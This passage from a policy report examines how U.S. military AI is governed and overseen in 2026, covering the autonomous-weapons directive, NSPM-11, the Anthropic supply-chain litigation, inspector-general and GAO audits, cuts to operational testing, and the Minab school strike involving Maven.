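The Congressional Research Service also lists a duty, in force until the end of 2029, to report annually to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 law extended this report to cover legal reviews. Congress should therefore hear about weapons that went through the process and those that officially skipped it, but still not about those that a service classified as exempt.

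Civilian agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have a more specific waiver. Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard for a particular high-impact system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. An auditor can test that finding because it must be based on a risk assessment of the system, whereas "urgent military need" requires only an opinion about the situation. However, the official who grants the civilian waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system and usually ranks well below a Deputy Secretary.

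The two approaches could be combined, and the White House has moved a little towards doing so. NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, calls for a new policy on AI in national security systems, which is to match M-25-21 as far as appropriate.

### Britain's decentralised approach

The British Ministry of Defence gives its organisations more discretion. Its main rule on AI, JSP 936, dates from 2024 and covers AI across defence, including software unrelated to weapons. It largely leaves each organisation, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, to appoint the people responsible for AI and arrange its own approvals.

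The broad coverage helps because a team cannot escape the rule by showing that its targeting software is not an autonomous weapon. Local officials are also more likely to understand the system they are reviewing. But an organisation that appoints its own approvers can choose people who share its priorities, much as Gujarat's plants could choose lenient auditors. A military officer, unlike those auditors, does not depend on winning next year's audit contract, but the hope of promotion could have a similar effect. The American directive at least sends its most sensitive cases to officials outside the service that wants the weapon.

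### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, replacing an earlier national security memorandum on AI. Besides setting the 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, NSPM-11 requires an annual review of the directive. The update had to fit the memorandum's policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also calls for rigorous testing. It is unclear from the text whether the senior review counts as an unnecessary barrier.

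The deadline fell on 3 September, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put it in early September. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The department may have a new directive that it has not released, though the Secretary would still have had to tell the defence committees. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, so some of the current rules for military AI may be secret.

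Critics worried about the short deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The office also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident, to get the host country to restrict American bases. Gallego asked for answers within two weeks, but a letter from one senator does not oblige the Pentagon to change anything.

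In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would require weapons to record how they selected targets and to have a way for people to stop them. It would also set up a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive. The difference matters because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive and report the change afterwards, while only Congress can change a law.

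The Senate bill would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With a much smaller office, the stricter law might lead to less checking than the current directive did when the office was fully staffed.

NSPM-11 also makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but only for a narrow set of duties. In the White House text, the sentence refers to "these obligations" and follows rules against censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. It does not mention mistaken strikes, which commanders must answer for under other military law. It probably restates an existing duty, since it says commanders shall "remain" accountable. The memorandum specifies no consequence for a commander who fails to meet these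 obligations.

Under its last clause, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its employees. Presidential orders usually include such a clause. A person whom the military unlawfully spied on could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but could not win by showing a breach of NSPM-11. If the Secretary missed the 90-day deadline, the memorandum gives no one grounds to sue over it. Enforcement depends on the president and lower officials choosing to follow up.

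The memorandum is stricter about companies interfering with AI systems that American forces depend on. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppliers that repeatedly break this rule face losing their contracts.

### A rule that puts the burden on the reviewer

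The directive requires a programme office to justify a weapon to senior officials, whereas Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 requires officials to justify a refusal. Unauthorised drones had been flying over American bases in growing numbers, and the equipment to stop them needed approvals for radio frequencies, network connections, weapons safety and legality.

The department's announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets out how the new process works:

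1. Every approval that could hold up a system gets a named owner, a timeline and a route for escalation.
2. An official who refuses a request must record the reason and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.
3. If the official has not acted within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the Secretary's office.
4. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the necessary information.
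5. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change has created a new risk.

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It also routes completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The task force, whose purpose is to get counter-drone systems into use, therefore receives the refusals and passes on the legal reviews.

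This can change decisions without changing any safety standard. Suppose a reviewer thinks that approving a system which later causes an accident would be 50 times as bad for their own career as an ordinary refusal. The reviewer will refuse when the chance of an accident is above 2%. If paperwork and attention from the Secretary's office make each refusal three times as bad for the reviewer, the threshold rises to 6%. The reviewer would then approve a system with a 4% chance of an accident, which they would have refused before.

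This may be an improvement. A base commander waiting months for a radio licence is in a similar position to the Punjab officials who had a slow accounting office. A drone attack could kill people during the wait, and the old process did not require anyone to record that risk. The memorandum also keeps some limits. An unanswered request moves up to the Secretary's office and is not automatically approved. Interim approvals require tests that support a finding of low or manageable risk, and the rules on when troops may use the equipment stay the same.

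The memorandum is also much easier to enforce than the weapons directive, because an auditor could list every request older than 30 days and check whether anyone told the Secretary's office. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" can't be audited that way. The Pentagon could use checkable rules like this for purposes other than speed, for example by requiring a named official to sign each finding that a weapon is exempt from senior review and send it to a central office.

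### The targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, covers how the armed forces choose what to attack. Besides the shift towards AI that initiates actions, NDTV quotes a passage saying that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The passage is in a new chapter on the future, so it describes what the military expects and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

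The doctrine does not override Directive 3000.09. AI that initiates an attack under human monitoring closely resembles the directive's supervised autonomous weapon, which is exempt from senior review only when it defends something against objects. An offensive version would need approval from the three senior officials, at least under the 2023 text. The missing update matters because, if a new directive exempted supervised weapons in general, the weapons that the doctrine foresees could be introduced without any senior review.

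A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If that is true, few current AI weapons would need the review, which would help explain why the public has heard so little about it. The statement is hard to check. The revised doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders who might raise an alarm after a strike such as the one on a school in Minab cannot compare what happened with the current rules.

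### A new command built from existing powers

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put much of the military's work on drones and robots under one four-star officer. It would be the 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). The 30 November planning memo, which Vincent obtained, schedules talks with Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, choosing a commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October 2027.

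Accounts differ on how much of this needs Congress. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new unified command by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says an existing law lets the president create such a command and notify Congress within 60 days, as happened with Space Command in 2019. The second account is probably right about the command itself, because it names the law and a precedent. It adds that the Senate must still confirm the four-star commander, and that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

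Under the plan to "delegate available authorities", Hegseth can delegate only powers he already has as Secretary. He could probably move staff, set priorities and tell the services to follow the new command's advice on drones. He could not freely give the command money that Congress had appropriated for something else. Much of the work has already begun without a new law. A small Pentagon office for unmanned systems can coordinate investments, recommend how to shift money between services and develop a new purchasing process.

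The Senate committee's bill would create a command similar to the Pentagon's planned AUTOWARCOM, with its own budget line but more limited purchasing powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for including the command in the defence bill looked weak. If Congress refuses to include it, Congress will keep control of the money but may have less say over how the command works, because delegated powers do not come with the conditions that a statute could impose.

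The Senate version would give the command authority over operational testing, so the organisation responsible for getting robots into use would also help judge whether they work. The officials planning the command also want units to have more choice. In an October letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that the military would decide which systems to expand based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. Combatant commanders could then pick a different mix for the Pacific than for Europe.

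Testing in realistic conditions is a good way to find out whether a drone works, but testing in combat fits awkwardly with the directive. The directive requires approval before operational use, though it does not treat exercises and experiments as fielding. If combat is part of the selection process, a covered weapon needs its second senior approval before the trial that is supposed to show whether it works.

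### Anthropic as a check on the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit what a military unit does. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered that vendors accept this condition.

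The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's account of the talks, in which the Pentagon first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025 and the company agreed to drop every restriction except those two. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products off the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

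The government's argument is partly about control. A model that refuses a task during an operation could endanger troops, and the company could change the model's behaviour in an update. Elected officials and the officers under them are supposed to decide how the country fights, within the law. Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong supports this argument, since a company that withholds a lawful capability replaces the officials' judgment with its own.

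Anthropic argues that it stated its limits openly and enforced them through a contract that the Pentagon was free to reject. The company says that the law on supply chain risks targets hostile actors, that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law requires, and that the real motive was to punish it for its public statements on AI safety. The Pentagon could also have only ended the contract, but its measures extended to the company's business with other defence contractors.

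The courts have split, largely because the two laws use different words.

| | Section 4713 of title 41 | Section 3252 of title 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "Any person" | "An adversary" |
| What the conduct is | Sabotage, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product | Sabotage, or to "otherwise subvert" a system |
| Court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | District Court for the Northern District of California |
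| Ruling | Upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 | Set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already ruled for Anthropic in March. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". The court found that enforcing a contract's limits in good faith did not count as sabotage by an adversary under the law, and that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

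The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports. In September the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant under this law. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's speech.

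Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or hostile because the words around it do. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* similarly argues that, on the majority's reading, a software company could be a supply chain risk because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

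Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. For now, the Section 4713 designation stands, and the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling does not bar the products from the rest of the federal government.

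The company's limits had some unusual strengths as a form of oversight. Anthropic knew the system better than any inspector and could build a restriction into the model itself. The military could not remove such a restriction on its own, whereas the Minuteman crews could open the locks on their missiles. The restriction also took effect before any harm occurred and did not depend on anyone reporting a breach.

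But Anthropic had no oversight mandate. It chose its own limits, could change them without asking the public, and could apply them only to its own product. Its leverage also depended on the Pentagon having no good substitute. NSPM-11 reduces that leverage by directing agencies to buy advanced models from several vendors, and its ban on suppliers blocking the use of a system may cover built-in refusals as well as remote switches. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract itself. The $200 million was about 0.02% of the company's reported valuation, which the appeals court put at more than $900 billion. A smaller supplier, or one that sells mostly to defence contractors, would have much more to lose from a designation and would probably give in sooner.

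Even a complete victory in court would only remove the label. The Pentagon could still stop doing business with Anthropic and buy a model from a company that sets no such limits.

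## What audits and investigations of military AI found

Unlike Anthropic, government auditors have an oversight mandate and wide access to information, but they cannot refuse or stop anything.

### What auditors can demand

The Department of Defense (DoD) inspector general's office audits the department from the inside. By law, it has access to whatever staff and materials it decides it needs. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a notice sent in June, cites this right and asks the units concerned to name two contacts within five days, one of them a senior executive, general or admiral. However, the Secretary of Defense can block an audit that touches on operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

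GAO can also demand records, and its head can sue an agency that withholds them.

Both bodies can publish their findings, recommend changes and check later whether they were made, but they cannot fine a unit, rewrite its rules or halt its work. The inspector general calls a recommendation "resolved" once managers agree to it or propose a suitable fix, even if nothing has changed yet. It is "closed" only after inspectors have verified the fix.

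The Pentagon's agreement with a recommendation is a poor guide to whether it will act on it. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on how the Pentagon tests weapons. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Eight months later it had addressed none of them, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The department has had longer to act on the seven recommendations on military AI that GAO made in March 2022, and it has carried out six. Most of the six asked for a strategy, a plan or a list of common terms, which a central office can write without changing what any programme office does.

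### The AI office's unfinished charter

The seventh recommendation, to define who is responsible for what in military AI, is still open. The inspector general examined the same gap in the 2024 evaluation, which found that the charter of the CDAO, the central AI office, was still in draft two years after its June 2022 deadline. The office's voluntary toolkit helped teams compare their projects with the department's ethical principles, but teams could ignore it without a waiver.

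Officials blamed the delay on how much coordination the charter needed and a shortage of policy staff. Meanwhile, the Department of Defense Inspector General found more than 60 official documents that still assigned duties to the four organisations the CDAO had replaced in 2022. The draft policies would cancel or absorb only six of those documents. The CDAO and the department's chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped.

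The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it acted on some of them. It gave the inspectors a finished plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy, and they closed that recommendation. It issued the charter in November 2024, the month the evaluation came out. The evaluation may have sped this up, since the inspectors noticed more work on the policies after they started asking questions. But officials had told GAO in September that they expected to publish the charter by October, so it might have appeared anyway.

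In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and ordered a new version of the charter. A year later, officials told GAO that they expected to finish the new charter, along with a companion directive on the roles of other organisations, by April 2027, almost five years after the original deadline.

Some analysts warned that the move would sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, disagrees in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, saying the office can concentrate on delivering AI to the forces now that it no longer has to run its own business operations. Both views may be right, because an office can deliver more while overseeing less. Its priorities now include seven projects from the department's January 2026 AI strategy, one of which puts AI agents into command systems. If the same office builds such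 systems and writes the guidance for them, it has less reason to write guidance that would slow them down.

The 2024 evaluation also covered less than its title suggests. The inspectors had planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI products, but they found such gaps in policy that they examined only policy and strategy. The follow-up that opened on 29 June 2026 will check whether offices have carried out open recommendations from five earlier reports, including the 2024 evaluation and a classified report on Maven, Palantir's targeting and command software. Unless the inspectors widen its scope, the follow-up will not assess whether any AI system works.

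### The fight over research budgets

The under secretary for research, to whom the CDAO now reports, also has trouble overseeing the services. The under secretary supervises the department's research and development, for which the president requested nearly $180 billion in fiscal year 2026, but the Army, Navy and Air Force draw up their own research budgets. According to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (February 2026), the under secretary's staff usually see only the headline figures and have less than two weeks to review them. One official estimated that the staff's data requests capture about 70 to 80% of the services' technology projects. If a service disagrees with the under secretary's priorities, the staff can only try to persuade it.

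GAO suggested that Congress give the under secretary budget certification authority, which would work as follows:

1. Each service sends its proposed research budget to the under secretary by 31 January of the year before the budget's fiscal year.
2. The under secretary reviews the proposal and decides whether it is adequate.
3. If it is not, a Pentagon official reports that to the defence committees of Congress.

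The authority would give the under secretary more time and information, and a way to alert the people who control the money, but the under secretary still could not change a service's budget.

All three services objected that certification would bring "delays, restricted autonomy, and increased workload". Army officials said it would add another layer of review to a budget that already goes through several. Navy officials said their own process takes 11 months and that the extra work would have limited value. GAO replied that the under secretary cannot do the job the law assigns without this authority, and that Congress has given similar powers to other Pentagon offices, including the chief information officer. The under secretary's staff described certification as the least intrusive option that would work.

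The services are right that they would lose some autonomy, because a service that expects to defend its budget before Congress will probably move some money towards the under secretary's priorities in advance. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, whether this is harmful depends on how far the two sides' goals differ, and GAO gives an example where they did. Several services would benefit from the Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders a shared picture of targets, but it was unclear which would take the lead, so the under secretary's office had to develop the prototype itself. Left alone, each service has reason to underfund projects that mostly benefit the others.

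Air Force officials objected more persuasively that the under secretary's office already receives more data than it has the resources to analyse. If so, a right to see budgets earlier will do little unless the office also gets more analysts. The office also has not set clear standards for judging the budgets. GAO found that the office's plans for 14 critical technologies varied widely in detail because nobody had issued guidance on what they should contain. Defense One's *Pentagon leaders should have more control over services' tech budgets, GAO suggests* also concludes that the technology chief needs to finish writing the strategy the services are supposed to follow.

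### Cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon's operational testing office has a stronger formal position. Its director approves the largest programmes' test plans and reports to Congress as well as the Secretary of Defense. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. The number of posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, but staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show that the recovery was uneven.

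| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The office's oversight list shrank as well, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, and others had merged or ended. The office also decided that some no longer needed oversight, and it is unclear how many of these it would have kept with a full staff. Even with the shorter list, there were about 3.8 programmes per civilian post, up from 2.1 before the cuts.

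The office's staff also lost access to its central store of test data for about two months when Hegseth ended contractor support, because a nonprofit contractor held the data. The office lost its senior deputy directors too, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals when they dealt with the services, according to Military Times. The cuts reduced the office's influence but did not change its legal powers.

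### The route with fewer testers

The testing office's coverage is thinnest among programmes using the middle tier of acquisition, a rapid route that skips some of the traditional steps and is supposed to finish within five years. The Pentagon has been using this route more, according to GAO's 2026 assessment of weapon programmes. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 its oversight list still included only 15 of about 110.

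Suppose that three of the 110 programmes hide a serious fault and the office picks its 15 at random. The chance that it misses all three is

(95/110) × (94/109) × (93/108) ≈ 0.64,

so the chance of covering at least one is about 36%. If testers find the fault in only half of the faulty programmes they cover, the chance of finding one falls to about 19%. To have an 80% chance of covering at least one, the office would need to oversee 46 programmes, three times as many as it does.

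The office presumably does better than this by choosing programmes that look risky, as Gujarat's pollution inspectors did. But it needs experts to recognise them, and staff told GAO that the cuts had left gaps in areas such as electronic warfare.

Random choice also assumes that the faulty programmes did not seek out the rapid route. The office's action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that the services could use that route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. Suppose a failed test would cost a programme $100 million in redesign and delay. A manager who expects the weapon to fail faces nearly the full cost on the traditional route, where testers would almost certainly examine it. On the rapid route, with 15 of 110 programmes on the list, the expected cost is about $14 million. A manager who is confident in the weapon saves much less by switching, so weak programmes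 may be concentrated on the rapid route, where testers are less likely to examine them.

GAO reports this as a worry among staff and does not say that any service has done it. The growth of the rapid route is weak evidence of it, because programmes have a good reason to want speed. Comparing the faults that troops later found in similar weapons from the two routes would be a better test.

To justify the cuts, the order cited a review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Breaking Defense. Hegseth estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he defended the wider changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait years for a weapon are in danger too, so a faster process could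 save lives even if it delivered more faulty weapons.

The department has published little evidence on whether it does. Congress told the testing office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its work, but the office had not done so by May 2026. Warren and other lawmakers asked in August for the analysis behind the savings estimate. They also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice a faulty weapon. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the smaller office had missed, though such a fault might take years to appear.

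GAO made no formal recommendations this time, but it raised questions for Congress, including whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee rapid-acquisition programmes. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. But the Secretary decides how much is enough, which allows for the two-thirds cut in the latest budget request.

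### The dismissed inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch of the Department of Defense, whose office had published the evaluation of the CDAO ten weeks earlier. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate the officials who sued, partly because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again. The head of GAO has more protection, with a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short.

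No public evidence links Storch's dismissal to his work on AI. Still, every later inspector general knows that a president can remove them without proving misconduct and that winning in court may not restore the job. This gives them a reason to avoid findings that would anger the president, much as bank examiners may hold back after seeing colleagues lose their posts because banks complained.

The Pentagon's inspectors have continued to publish findings critical of the department. On 13 May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026) released an evaluation of the department's programme for preventing civilian harm. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped funding the programme's data systems, ended its steering committee's meetings, and lost or reassigned many of its staff. The inspectors warned that the department might therefore fail to comply with a policy that federal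 law requires. The Pentagon replied that it had made no final decision on the programme and would meet its legal duties.

The office kept reporting after the dismissals, but they may have affected its work in less visible ways. Outsiders don't know whether inspectors decided against starting some audits or softened the wording of their reports.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Before that evaluation came out, investigators had given military commanders their findings on a case in which the missing civilian-harm staff may have mattered. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

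The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood on land once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but commercial satellite images show that it had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. But *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports, citing three people, that within a week the military's own first checks pointed to an American strike. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime.

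American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the wider campaign, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The software combines more than 150 data sources and lets commanders manage an attack from choosing targets to giving orders.

The explanation of the error comes mostly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke to the press. They say the targeting database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site. One analyst reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Preparing the target lists, which used to take hours, took several minutes. Some people at Central Command, the headquarters that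 ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why.

The officials also point to cuts in civilian-harm staff. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school site. The Intercept (2026) reported that the department's Civilian Protection Center shrank from 40 staff to nine. Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). But a review by these staff had never been mandatory, and the officials did not know whether one would have caught the mistake.

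An earlier account is mostly compatible with this one, although they seem to disagree about the role of AI. In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to update the database, an error they thought AI would have been unlikely to make. People probably made the original mistake years earlier, and others later relied on software to catch it without checking that it could. If so, Maven may have worked as designed while its users misunderstood the design, as NSA staff had misunderstood their alert list.

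Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. But after the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already found some. So such a check was feasible, at least by then, but apparently nobody had required one.

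Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike and said that a human makes the final decision. If Amodei's account is accurate, a supplier can set limits on the military's use of its model without being able to tell whether the military followed them.

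### What remains unpublished

The Pentagon's report on Minab would settle much of this. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. Lawmakers demanded publication in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth's advisers later told staff they intended to wait until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

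By early July the military had also not ordered the review that usually follows a major strike, in which analysts, normally from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace this review, and that the delay since April reflected failures that went back years. Cohen's other sources said that the military could have done both at once, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned, while commanders who could have used it kept ordering strikes.

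Congress may force the Pentagon to release the report. The House's draft defence bill would give its armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Officials involved in the inquiry say the report has been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing. The Pentagon could delay the House deadline if it decides when the report is complete. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

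A second unpublished document, the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, may matter as much. Inspectors finished it on 10 February 2026, 18 days before the strike. The agency analyses satellite images, so the evaluation may have covered the kind of information that was wrong at Minab. Its one recommendation is classified and still open. The OIG has not released even a redacted version, so the public cannot tell whether the inspectors had found a relevant weakness before the strike or had looked at something else.

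### What audits cannot show about combat

GAO and the inspectors mostly checked whether the Pentagon had the rules, staff and plans to prevent errors. None of their published reports measures how often AI contributes to a mistaken strike. An inspector general can examine combat operations more directly, and in May the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command chooses its targets. But an audit of procedures can confirm that every required person approved a target without showing that any of them looked at it carefully.

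The Minab inquiry can explain one failure in detail, but not how common such failures are. American and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. If, for example, they would have hit only 2,000 without AI and misidentified one in 500, they would have made four errors. If AI halved that error rate but allowed them to hit all 13,000, they would have made 13. Each strike would have been safer for civilians, but the war as a whole would have been more dangerous because there were more strikes. Nobody has published the error rate with or without AI, so AI could have either increased or reduced the overall danger to civilians.

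To estimate the error rate, auditors would have to examine ordinary strikes as thoroughly as notorious ones, because some errors leave no survivors or reporters to bring them to light. If 13 of the 13,000 targets were mistakes, auditors would need to review about 2,700 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of including even one. They would also need records of what the software recommended, what the operator saw and how long the operator took to decide. The Senate's bill would require targeting records for weapons, but that requirement may not cover Maven, which recommends targets and leaves the selection to a person.

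## What the rules for AI developers require and leave open

Most overseers of AI companies lack the access to records that GAO and the Pentagon's inspectors have, and most cannot stop a release. Developers of advanced models in the United States are subject to California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act. Six companies have also signed a voluntary White House Accord, and the federal government asks developers for access to new models before release. Companies that offer their models in the European Union must also follow its AI Act.

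| Regime | Who can look inside | Who can stop a release | Maximum penalty | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The law gives nobody a right to inspect | Nobody | $1 million per violation | Risk thresholds, tests, safeguards, release date |
| RAISE Act | Depends on rules that a new state office can write | No approval needed before release | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Much the same as in California |
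| EU AI Act | The European Commission can demand documents and test the model | The Commission, if it finds a serious risk | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | How to assess and reduce risk, release date |
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | The company | None | Its controls, its auditor, its response to the audit |
| Federal pre-release access | Government evaluators, if the company agrees | Nobody under the framework itself | None | Formally, whether to take part |

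### California and the company's own framework

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company recognises a model that could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

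The law lists the topics a company's framework must cover, and the company decides what to say about them. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, but apparently not for writing a weak one that covers every required topic.

A good argument for this arrangement is that developers know which tests are informative, and their methods change faster than a legislature can amend a statute. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. A statutory list of tests written in 2025 would probably have missed some of the dangers of 2026. The California law also gave force to promises that companies could previously break without legal consequence.

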